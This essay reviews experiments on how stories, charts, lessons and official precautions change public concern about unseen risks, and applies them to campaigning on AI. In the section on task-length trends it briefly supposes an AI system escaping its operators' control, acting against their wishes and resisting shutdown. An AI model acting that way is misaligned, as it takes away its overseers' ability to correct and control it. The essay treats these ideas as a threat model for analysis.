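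The science result gives a reason to doubt that closeness causes support at the rate the correlation suggests. At that rate, the story should have raised support by about 0.33 SD, but support rose by only 0.10, and the top of the interval is 0.24. Perhaps another part of the exercise pushed support down. About an eighth of the substantive complaints in that study were that the writer had become absorbed in a personal predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. Or the closeness people get from a writing exercise may raise support less than the closeness they already had. In the satellite study, support rose by more than closeness could account for, so people must have taken something else from the story, such as an understanding of what satellites do.

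In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) also found that increased empathy did not bring the expected support. They gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on two possible climates in 2050 or an AI-written letter from someone living then. In one version of the letter, the writer was the parent's own child. The letters raised empathy with people in 2050 by about 0.6 points. Each point of empathy was associated with about half a point more support for climate policy on a seven-point scale, so support should have risen by about 0.3 points. Neither letter raised support, and neither clearly increased donations. The letter from the parent's own child had no more effect than the other letter, and both made the better future seem less likely.

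Most Americans took sides on climate long ago, so this null result fits the idea of settled opinions. The comparison is a bit shaky because the analysis excluded people who had not opened both scenarios, leaving 659 parents in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. Also, these parents read a letter, whereas the Michigan participants wrote their own stories. The Michigan team tested its tool only as a whole, so nobody knows yet whether the writing, the personal details or the opening caused the effect.

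### What to expect for AI

Neither Michigan experiment involved harm from AI, though other researchers have tested a vivid story about AI on the public. If the familiarity result applies to AI, a personal story about losing control of it should have the most effect on people who have never thought about how that could happen, and little on people who follow the debate. But the science study suggests that not knowing the details isn't enough for a story to have an effect. People who have already decided, perhaps along with their party, that AI regulation is a good or bad idea may respond as participants did in the science study. So the story would probably work less well once AI has become a partisan issue.

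AI stories are also harder to check against daily life than the satellite story was. About a third of the substantive comments on what worked in the satellite study were about discovering a hidden dependence, for instance on card payments, which a participant can confirm by noticing that she never carries cash. She can't learn from her daily routine whether an AI system would resist being shut down, so she might find a story about it far-fetched. That may not stop the story from working, since some satellite participants complained that theirs was "a bit too doomsday to be believable" and the average effect was still large. Distrust of the tool is less likely to be an obstacle, because the stories also raised closeness among people with unfavourable views of AI.

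The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Quotas matched them to the US population on age, sex and party, but everyone had already completed at least 100 studies with a 98% approval rate. Unlike these participants, most members of the public probably won't write for seven minutes when asked unless they are paid.

Participants also answered the questions straight after writing, with no later follow-up, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. The closest evidence comes from political conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), about 14% remained after five to ten months. If the satellite effect faded at the same rate, it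 would fall from 0.67 SD to about 0.26 after a month and 0.09 after five to ten months. Stories that people write themselves may have longer-lasting effects than arguments from a chatbot, but nobody has tested how long the satellite effect lasts.

### Informing people or persuading them

Some participants learned from the satellite story that banks and power grids rely on timing signals from satellites, and several had never considered what they would do without card payments. But the tool's design also borrows from research on persuasion. The tool never states the policy argument, because people argue back less when nobody lectures them. Its instructions required the satellite story to end with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot".

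The story also left out much of what someone would need to judge the policy. It began with the attack already under way, so it didn't indicate how likely an attack was, and the researchers' questions about closeness didn't cover likelihood either. 17% of the substantive complaints were that the story didn't explain how the attack caused the disruption or how anyone could prevent it. Participants became more supportive of spending money on satellite security without learning whether the money would help.

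The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the tool to make an invented risk feel personal. They think it is less dangerous than AI content that people only read, because participants write their own stories and can reject any suggestion. They also told participants the topic in advance, though they admit another operator could skip that step. Being able to reject suggestions looks like weak protection. Participants who accepted more AI text felt no closer to the issue and were no more supportive than those who accepted less, so the influence probably comes from the scenario and the opening, which the operator controls. A University of Michigan article, also titled *The As-If Machine*, advertises that researchers can set up a new scenario by changing a few lines in a file, which a lobbyist could do too.

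A rule requiring accuracy might help more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a chatbot argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, by 12 to 14 points out of 100. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the rise to about 5 points, while its arguments against the theories worked nearly as well.

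Accuracy is harder to enforce when a harm has never happened, because there is no record to check the story against. An honest story could at least state how likely experts think the event is, how much they disagree, and what the proposed policy would do about it. Researchers could also test the tool on a policy that experts agree would not work. If support for that policy rose just as much, the story would be persuading people without helping them choose between good and bad policies.

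## Lake ice: showing a slow trend that has already begun

The main appeal of observed-trend framing is that people can check a chart of past measurements, but not a story about an imagined event. However, many trends worth showing are slow, and people easily dismiss slow change. Experiments on lake ice found a way to make a slow trend look more serious, although they measured how much damage people saw in a chart, not whether people wanted the government to act.

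### The lake in Townsville

*Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, compared two ways of charting a warming climate. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the local lake. Half saw a chart of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those winters. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town.

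Among the 766 Americans in the analysis, people who saw the temperature chart gave an average rating of 6.6, and people who saw the ice chart gave 7.5. The effect was 0.40 SD, which is large for a two-minute task. A repeat with 440 people had the same result. In another experiment with 301 people, the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures in case people had missed the rise, but the ice chart still produced higher ratings.

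An invented series of twenty winters shows why the two charts look so different. Suppose that a town warms by 0.1°C a winter, with some random variation, and that its lake freezes whenever the winter averages below −2°C:

| Winters | Average temperature of each winter (°C) | Five-winter average | Did the lake freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −2.7, −3.3, −2.2, −2.9, −2.9 | −2.8 | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes |
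| 6–10 | −2.9, −1.8, −2.6, −2.1, −2.1 | −2.3 | yes, no, yes, yes, yes |
| 11–15 | −1.6, −1.8, −2.4, −1.9, −1.3 | −1.8 | no, no, yes, no, no |
| 16–20 | −1.9, −0.9, −1.6, −0.8, −1.3 | −1.3 | no, no, no, no, no |

The temperatures rise by half a degree every five winters, and a cold winter like the thirteenth can make the change hard to see. The lake froze in nine of the first ten winters but only one of the last ten, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that something happened to the town around the tenth winter.

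### Do people see a sudden change?

Liu and colleagues think this illusion of a sudden change partly explains the higher ratings. In a second experiment, they asked 392 people whether the data contained a point that departed sharply from the usual pattern. All the series changed gradually, but 73% of people who saw the ice data said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The ice group also agreed more about when the change had happened.

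A statistical model made a similar mistake. For each year, it calculated how well the data would fit one constant pattern before that year and another after it. With the ice records, the results tended to point to a few likely years for a break. With temperatures, the likely years were less clear, because ordinary variation between winters could account for a gradual rise. But the model didn't include the possibility of a steady trend, so its results show that an ice record looks like a break without showing that a careful analyst would have to see one. In the invented series of twenty yes-or-no observations, a sudden fall in the chance of freezing from 90% to 10% fits the record only about 2.4 times as well as a steady decline from 97.5% to 2.5%, which isn't enough to tell the two apart.

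The illusion of a sudden change probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Among people who saw the ice chart, those who noticed a sudden change rated the damage one point higher than those who didn't. Even if noticing it caused that whole difference, 17 extra people in every hundred noticing it would raise the average by 0.17 points. The ice group's average in this experiment was about 0.8 points higher, so the illusion would account for about a fifth of the effect. The true share may be larger, because a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of what people saw, but other causes could also contribute.

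One possible explanation is that a frozen lake means something to people, such as a chance to skate, and a temperature doesn't. The researchers tested this by giving 200 people yes-or-no charts labeled either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or by whether the winter was above or below 29°F. The freezing labels made some difference when the trend was unclear and little when it was obvious. Another possible explanation is that a yes-or-no chart is easier to read.

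The two Townsville charts did not represent quite the same warming, although Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist "We are not hoodwinking people" on the grounds that they did. The researchers matched the charts on correlation, which measures how closely the values follow the passing years and is 1 for a perfect straight line. Turning temperatures into yes-or-no answers discards information and lowers the correlation, from 0.84 to 0.76 in the invented series above. If a real lake's ice record had a correlation of 0.47, as one of the Townsville charts did, the underlying temperatures would have a correlation of about 0.6. The matching temperature chart therefore showed less warming than the ice implied. People who saw the ice chart thought the town had warmed more than people who saw the temperature chart did, and they may have been partly right.

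An experiment with records from five real lakes avoided this problem, and the gap was slightly larger (7.8 against 6.7, or 0.49 SD, among 235 people). But Liu and colleagues chose the five lakes with the strongest ice trends from 20 candidates, which favoured the ice charts. The effect is probably real but somewhat smaller than these figures.

None of the ratings concerned policy, and the researchers themselves describe making the change more noticeable as a first step towards action.

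### Why gradual change goes unnoticed

People notice weather that departs from what they think of as normal, and their idea of normal moves. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week mentioned the weather. People posted more about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season. After about five years of the same unusual cold, though, they no longer found it worth mentioning. The comparison they seemed to be making was with the weather of two to eight years earlier:

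surprise = this winter's temperature − average temperature of the winters two to eight years back

If people in a town that warms by 0.1°C a year base their expectations on an average centred five years back, a typical winter is 0.5°C warmer than they expect. The gap is the same after 20 years of warming as after 80, when the town is 8°C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues found that temperatures from two to four years earlier shape expectations most, which makes the gap even smaller. They applied their estimates to a high-emissions projection for the United States and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would feel cooler than expected.

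People stopped remarking on unusual temperatures even though the temperatures still bothered them. The researchers checked the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather and found that unusual temperatures still made those posts gloomier after five to ten years. If people had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, this effect should have faded. The evidence is less precise for heat than for cold.

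Posting about the weather is very different from having an opinion on a carbon tax, and Moore and colleagues say that the connection to policy support needs more research. Their result does suggest that a good chart has to let people compare the present with years they don't remember, for example by putting 1939 beside 2019, because someone who remembers only the last few winters can't see an eighty-year trend.

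### Past changes or future ones?

Liu and colleagues compared two depictions of the past, so they did not test whether a trend that has already happened wins more support than a projection. Testing that requires presenting the same change both ways and then asking about policy. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* did this with 535 American adults, who saw 14 pairs of photographs, each showing a healthy environment and a degraded one. Half the participants saw the photographs labeled "past" and "present", and the other half saw the same photographs labeled "present" and "future".

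After adjusting for political orientation, people who saw past changes were about 0.11 SD more supportive of policies to limit climate change, such as renewable energy, and 0.13 SD more supportive of policies to adapt to it. Chance could explain both differences. Adjusting for attitudes to inequality instead gave differences of about 0.15 and 0.17 SD, which just reached statistical significance. Observed changes may therefore have a small advantage over predicted ones, but this experiment makes a large advantage unlikely. The experiment can't show whether either set of photographs raised support, because everyone saw one or the other.

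The labels had a clearer effect on certainty. Moderates and conservatives were more certain that climate change was happening if they had seen past changes, which would fit with people doubting forecasts more than measurements. But the labels did not clearly affect how soon people expected to feel the effects of climate change, or whether they agreed to sign a petition about it.

The photographs came from Baldwin and Lammers (2016), *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, which reported six studies in which comparisons with the past, unlike comparisons with the future, won over conservatives. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the six with 999 people, five times the original number. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications,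 lists the attempt as a failure. This was surprising because social scientists betting on the results had put the study among the 12 most likely to succeed, and ten of those 12 did. The approach may still work on other political issues, since FORRT's *Past-focused temporal communication overcomes conservatives' resistance to liberal political ideas* records a successful replication of a later study of such issues by Baldwin and Lammers. For climate policy, though, replacing a forecast with a record of the past probably won't help a campaign much.

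### When a trend doubles

Lake ice disappears slowly, and people overlook it. A quantity that keeps doubling causes a different problem, because people tend to extend it in a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Suppose that a country has 30,000 cases of a virus and that the number doubles every three days:

cases after *t* days = 30,000 × 2^(*t* ÷ 3)

Fifteen days later, after five doublings, there are 960,000 cases. Someone who remembers that the last three days added 15,000 cases and expects the same increase every three days predicts 105,000. She would reasonably think closing schools was an overreaction.

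*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments on this mistake, run in the United States in March 2020. Participants first guessed the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

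In the second experiment, some participants read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. They gave more accurate guesses and were more supportive of social distancing than people who hadn't read them (p = 0.019). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the misconception, because the control group was never told the doubling time, which is frightening in itself.

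The third experiment is more convincing. Everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. One group then guessed the number 15 days ahead directly, while the other first made guesses at three-day intervals. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so working through the doublings seems to have raised both the estimates and the support. Lammers and colleagues don't give the size of the change in support in SD. They suspect that the correction worked because the virus was already in the news and threatened people's own families. Earlier attempts to correct the bias, on less pressing subjects, had mostly failed.

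### From AI capability to harm

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, names exponential growth bias as one reason why warnings about AI have little effect. It argues that people who expect steady progress find it unrealistic that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with research on the bias in general.

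A campaigner could show the trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If this length is one hour today and doubles every six months, it will be 64 hours in three years, more than a week and a half of full-time work. A person who extended the last half-year's gain in a straight line would expect four hours. Taking her through the six doublings, as Lammers and colleagues did with COVID-19 cases, would probably change her expectations about AI. It might not change her view of AI policy, because completing a longer programming task isn't in itself a harm, as a COVID-19 case is.

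To get from the chart to a loss of control over AI, she has to accept several further claims:

1. The test reflects work outside it. Test tasks usually have clear goals and a definite way to score the result, which much real work lacks.
2. The growth continues. It could stall if money, chips or data run short, or it could speed up.
3. A system at the predicted level would be able to do the harm. Finishing a long programming task doesn't show that a system could escape its operators' control.
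4. It would act against its operators' wishes. A very capable system might reliably do as it is told.
5. Nobody would stop it in time.

Suppose that she puts the chance of these claims at 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 40%, each on the assumption that the ones before it are true. Multiplying these figures gives a 10% chance of the harm. If a chart then convinces her that the growth will almost certainly continue, and she raises the second figure from 80% to 95%, the chance of the harm rises only to 12%. A steeper trend might also make her think that a future system would be more able to do harm, but she would learn little from it about the last two claims. Incidents in which AI agents have broken their limits are more direct evidence about those claims.

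A chart that levels off doesn't prove that people are safe either. A system could do serious damage with skills the test never measured, or the tasks could have become too easy to tell the best models apart.

A lake that no longer freezes is a loss to anyone who liked skating on it. But many people will see rising AI capability as good news, and AI companies use similar charts to promote their products. The same chart could lead one viewer to support a pause in AI development and another to invest in it. This difference in reactions is a stronger reason for caution about applying the lake result to AI than any weakness in the experiments, because it could reverse the effect, not just reduce it.

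A campaigner could still borrow the yes-or-no format, for instance by recording each year whether the best AI model could finish a full day's programming task. That would be easier to grasp than a curve of task lengths, and it would remind people who have grown used to chatbots what AI used to be unable to do. But the campaigner would have to choose what success rate counts as a "yes". Requiring 80% instead of 50% would move the first "yes" to a later year, and either choice would make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A fair chart would state the success rate and show the underlying measurements beside the yes-or-no record. A demonstration of AI doing the viewer's own job would also depend on what counts as doing it.

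Experiments that show people charts of AI progress and then ask them about policy are hard to find, and there may be none. A useful experiment would show one group the measured trend, a second group a projection of it, a third group the trend with an explanation of how greater capability could lead to harm, and a fourth group nothing. It would then ask everyone separate questions about how capable they expect AI to become, how worried they are, and whether they support a particular law. If the chart raised people's expectations of AI but not their support for the law, they would have believed the trend without accepting the argument that connects it to harm.

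## Nanotechnology and mobile-phone masts: teaching people about a harm nobody has seen

A chart of AI progress doesn't explain how greater capability could lead to harm, but teaching could. People have to hear of an effect before they can ask a government to guard against it, and they have to know more than its name to tell a useful precaution from a useless one. Teaching them more should raise support for precaution only if ignorance keeps support low and if people who learn the same facts move in the same direction. Experiments on nanotechnology and mobile-phone masts, two technologies whose feared harms nobody had observed, give reasons to doubt both conditions.

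### Two paragraphs about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the making of things at the scale of atoms and molecules, where materials can behave very differently from larger pieces of the same substance. In a December 2006 survey of Americans, reported in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), 53% had heard nothing at all about it and 28% just a little. Of the few who had heard more, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. Earlier polls had shown the same pattern, and some researchers concluded that the public would view nanotechnology more favorably as it learned more. If they were right, teaching people about this unseen harm would make them less interested in precaution.

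Braman and colleagues tested this on 1,862 adults. About 1,500 of them read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, smaller computers and better treatments for disease. The risks were that some particles might harm people who breathed them in, damage the environment, or make it possible to build invisible monitoring devices. The text described research on the risks as inconclusive. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits were greater.

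The researchers also asked 30 questions about how society should work and used the answers to place people on two scales. The first runs from individualists, who like markets and private choice, to communitarians, who distrust the pursuit of self-interest. The second runs from hierarchs, who dislike challenges to people in authority, to egalitarians, who dislike the inequality that commerce produces. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about danger to values like these because it is uncomfortable to think that something they admire does harm. Individualists, for example, would be reluctant to accept that an industry is dangerous, because the danger would be a reason to restrain it.

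The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers favour the benefits.

| Values | Definition only | Benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

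On average, the information made no difference to people's views of nanotechnology. But hierarchical individualists who had read it were more favourable than those who hadn't, and communitarians of both kinds were less favourable. Egalitarian communitarians liked nanotechnology slightly more than hierarchical individualists did when neither group had read the information, but 0.24 points less when both had.

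The researchers call this polarisation, which overstates an effect of a quarter of a point. The four value groups averaged fewer than 100 informed readers each. The team also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. Even then, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was only marginally significant, though the split between individualists and communitarians was firmer. The experiment is decent evidence that people with different values can read the same paragraphs and draw different conclusions, but weak evidence about how far apart they end up.

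### Is ignorance the problem?

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) rejected the idea that disagreement about a new technology comes simply from ignorance, because giving people the same balanced facts did not draw them together. According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing of nanotechnology, yet 90% had a view on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Some of those views were probably guesses, since the question offered no middle answer, but respondents could have skipped it.

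The researchers attribute the enthusiasm of well-informed people to who chooses to become informed. Kahan points out in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who are already keen on technology read about new inventions before others do. In the survey, people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that, so something else about them, such as individualist values, must have produced both the reading and the lack of worry. The experiment supports this explanation, since the average view of people who had known little about nanotechnology was the same whether or not they read the paragraphs.

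Supporters of education can reasonably object that the two paragraphs taught people very little. They came to fewer than 150 words and listed concerns without explaining how a particle might damage a lung, how likely that was, or what a regulator could do about it. They also gave roughly equal weight to each side, which left readers with little but their values to go on. A longer course on a risk about which scientists largely agreed might bring people's views closer together.

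Braman and colleagues expect the opposite outside the laboratory, where people pick sources that suit them. Both predictions go beyond the data. The team does think communicators can present facts in ways that people with different values will accept. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which worked with them, describes a later experiment on how framing can widen or narrow the divide.

The experiment also didn't measure views on policy. Someone can think that nanotechnology will do far more good than harm and still want a law requiring companies to test the particles in sunscreen.

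### Mobile-phone masts

People can also learn about a possible danger from the precautions taken against it. Mobile-phone masts and handsets emit radio-frequency electromagnetic fields. Scientists have not established any harm to health from these fields below the international exposure limits, but they can't rule out harm from long or heavy use. In 2000 a British expert group judged that the balance of evidence showed no adverse effects, but still recommended a precautionary approach.

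Officials hoped such measures would calm people. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested whether they did, using 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read that there was a debate about electrosmog and that an international commission considered current limits adequate. Some also read about one of three precautions: advice to keep exposure as low as possible, demands from local communities to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a long time.

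People who read about any of the precautions felt more threatened, by roughly half a standard deviation judging from the test statistics, though the effect of the advice to minimise exposure was not quite significant on its own. Half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was enough, which had no clear effect. Reading about what officials and communities were doing therefore seems to have worried people more than a plain statement of scientific doubt, although that statement was only one sentence long.

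In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing sites for masts. People who read about it did not clearly feel more threatened, but they had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

Later studies found smaller effects. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test with 3,902 students in nine countries, including Brazil and Japan. It found only partial support for the original result, but no sign that precautions reassured anyone. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) pooled the experiments and estimated that information about precautions raises the perceived risk of masts by 0.17 SD (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24) and of handsets by 0.16 SD, about a third of the original effect.

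The kind of precaution probably matters too. In *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece one of three texts. One described radio-frequency fields and said that scientists had found no harm below the legal limits. Another added tips for reducing their exposure, such as using a headset. The longest also explained how precaution differs from preventing a known risk.

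The tips did not clearly raise worry or lower trust, and people who read them felt more able to protect themselves. However, they rated phones as more dangerous for someone who takes no precautions, by 0.27 SD. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 1,448 people, also found that such tips raised only this measure, and only in Germany. The newer studies may have found less alarm because people can use a headset themselves, whereas a stricter limit for masts depends on someone else's decision, but nobody has compared the two kinds of precaution in one experiment.

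People who read the explanation of precaution were 0.19 SD more worried than people who read the shortest text, though not clearly more worried than people who read only the tips. The researchers had expected the explanation to reassure people by showing that a precaution doesn't imply a proven danger. In *Improving precautionary communication in the EMF field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft similarly found, in a study of 1,717 Australians, that neither making the advice more consistent nor explaining how well the precautions work lowered the perceived risk.

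Perhaps any information about a possible danger makes people think about it for longer. In the German and Greek survey, people who got the longest text spent about nine minutes, while those who got the shortest spent six and a half. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* cites an experiment in which brochures about the fields raised perceived risk whether or not they mentioned precautions. If that result is typical, mentioning precautions may explain less of the rise in perceived risk than the earlier experiments suggest.

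People who report worry about an issue on a questionnaire don't necessarily care much about it in daily life. In a survey that Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues (2025) cite, 30% of people reported high concern about electromagnetic fields but rarely thought about them. Only 13% were concerned and thought about them often.

### When is official caution a sign of danger?

Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that people treat a precaution as a cue that the risk might be real. Officials wouldn't bother, the thought goes, if there were nothing to worry about. This can be a sensible inference, and probability theory shows when:

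odds of danger after the news = odds before × (chance that officials act if there is a danger ÷ chance that they act if there is none)

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a mast is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. She believes officials would restrict masts 90% of the time if they were dangerous and 10% of the time if they were safe. A restriction is then nine times as likely if masts are dangerous, so news of one should raise her estimate to 50%. But if officials would restrict safe masts 60% of the time because voters are nervous, a restriction is only 1.5 times as likely if masts are dangerous, and her estimate should rise to just 14%.

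Masts look more like the nervous-voter case. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station* (Dolan and Rowley, 2009), written by two people from mobile-industry bodies, traces the calls for precaution to public concern and perceived scientific uncertainty. Their employers had an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the British group's advice. If officials adopt a rule to calm worried residents and the rule makes a resident more worried, that resident is partly treating the public's fear as evidence of danger. This also makes differences between countries hard to interpret. Greece has stricter limits than Germany and a far more worried public (4.3 compared with 2.6 on a seven-point scale), but the limits could be a cause of the worry or a response to it.

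People have the most reason to infer danger from a precaution when officials know something the public doesn't, rarely act without cause, and lose something by acting. They would have good reason to worry if a government delayed a profitable AI system after seeing confidential test results, but not if a politician promised to "get tough on AI" because the phrase polled well. Officials may know little more than anyone else about a harm that has never occurred.

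People can also draw a conclusion from official inaction. If the resident has the more discerning officials and they do nothing, her estimate should fall from 10% to about 1%. Someone who assumes that governments would have stepped in by now if AI were dangerous is reasoning the same way. That reasoning would be mistaken if governments don't act promptly on dangers they can't yet see.

The officials in these studies saw extra worry as a failure, but a campaigner for precaution might welcome it, since a modest first rule on AI could lead people to take the risk more seriously. Whether people would then support further rules remains a guess, because these experiments measured worry, perceived danger and trust, but not that support.

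### A lesson that worked

Teaching has sometimes raised support. In the coronavirus experiment described earlier, Americans who worked through how fast cases would double became more supportive of social distancing than people who had the same facts but guessed the total directly. That lesson had several advantages over the nanotechnology paragraphs. Nobody had to be persuaded that the virus was harmful. The lesson corrected one mistake with a right answer, and it described no benefits to weigh against the danger. The correction also gave people a direct reason to support distancing, which slows the doubling.

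There is similar but weaker evidence for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* reviews earlier research and concludes that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. Most of these harms have already happened somewhere, so a teacher can show an example. To teach people about losing control of AI, a teacher has to persuade them that the harm is possible before explaining how large it could be.

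### Who worries about AI?

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 about eight possible results of AI. Average concern was 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Faked photos and audio in elections caused the most concern, and almost 40% of people were extremely concerned about them. Only one of the eight, robots becoming conscious, is even somewhat similar to loss of control, but not the same.

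The researchers then estimated how concern varied with people's beliefs and experience, adjusting for traits such as sex, race, education, income and party. The table shows the associated differences in concern, in points on seven-point scales. For the three beliefs, each figure is the difference associated with one more point of agreement.

| | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI further |
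|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
| Thinks science solves problems more than it creates them | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Thinks scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Thinks Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 |

Belief in precaution is associated much more strongly with concern about AI than with opposition to it. The model predicts that people who strongly agree with the precaution statement differ from those who strongly disagree by about 1.3 points in concern but only 0.4 in support for development. Many people apparently want AI to go ahead and scientists to be careful with it. The survey included no questions about particular laws.

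These figures are all correlations, so they don't show what teaching would do. Using a chatbot may make people comfortable with AI, or people who are already comfortable with AI may be more likely to try one. The precaution statement is about AI, so people may agree with it because they are already worried. The researchers' measure of trust in science is closer to a measure of optimism about it, since the question was whether science solves problems or creates new ones.

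Palm and colleagues also cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. The same pattern misled observers of nanotechnology, and it may have the same explanation here. Another reason not to conclude that learning about AI reassures people is that someone who uses a chatbot every day learns what it is good for, but not why a more capable system might resist being shut down.

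A short, balanced lesson about loss of control would therefore probably leave average opinion about where it was, while moving some people towards precaution and others away from it. Whether the parties differ is a poor guide to whether this will happen. Republicans and Democrats did not clearly differ in the 2024 survey, but they did not clearly diverge over nanotechnology either, even though people with different values did. A split isn't certain, since some statements about AI have narrowed disagreement. A lesson is more likely to raise support if it addresses one misunderstanding and is followed by a policy that plainly addresses the danger.

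Few studies have directly tested teaching people about AI's dangers; one of them tested a lecture at Harvard. Outside an experiment, a campaign also has to attract participants. If technology enthusiasts are the first to sign up for a course on AI, as they were the first to read about nanotechnology, its early graduates will be more favourable to AI than the public, whatever the course teaches them.

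## The ozone layer: public action before any damage was measured

In the 1970s, Americans cut back on spray cans because of a theory that the gas inside was thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The government then banned most sprays that used the gas. Both happened before anyone had measured a loss of ozone that they could blame on the gas. The experiments on nanotechnology and phone masts give little reason to expect such a response to a harm that nobody had seen.

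### From a hypothesis to a ban

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans because they react with almost nothing. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability also made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. Each chlorine molecule then destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules in a chain reaction, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, a magazine article from the period. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years earlier. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) recounts that by November 1974 a campaign group was petitioning for an immediate ban on CFC sprays, citing a Harvard forecast that a tenth of the ozone layer would be gone within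 15 years.

A US government task force reported in *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975) that scientists had detected a CFC in the stratosphere but could not confirm by direct measurement that ozone was falling. It estimated that past emissions had removed between 0.5% and 1% of the ozone, but natural swings were much larger. Ozone over the northern hemisphere seemed to have risen by 5–10% between 1955 and 1970, then dropped by 1–2%. The average would have to stay 5–10% lower for several years before anyone could confidently blame human activity. The task force also warned that ozone would keep falling for about a decade after emissions stopped and might take more than a century to recover, so waiting for a clear measurement would have meant accepting a much bigger loss.

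Consumers were reacting before any federal restriction. Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but it fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, which *Resources* attributes to bad publicity. The whole fall took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have dropped by about 30%. The United States was in a recession, but so were other countries, and their use didn't fall.

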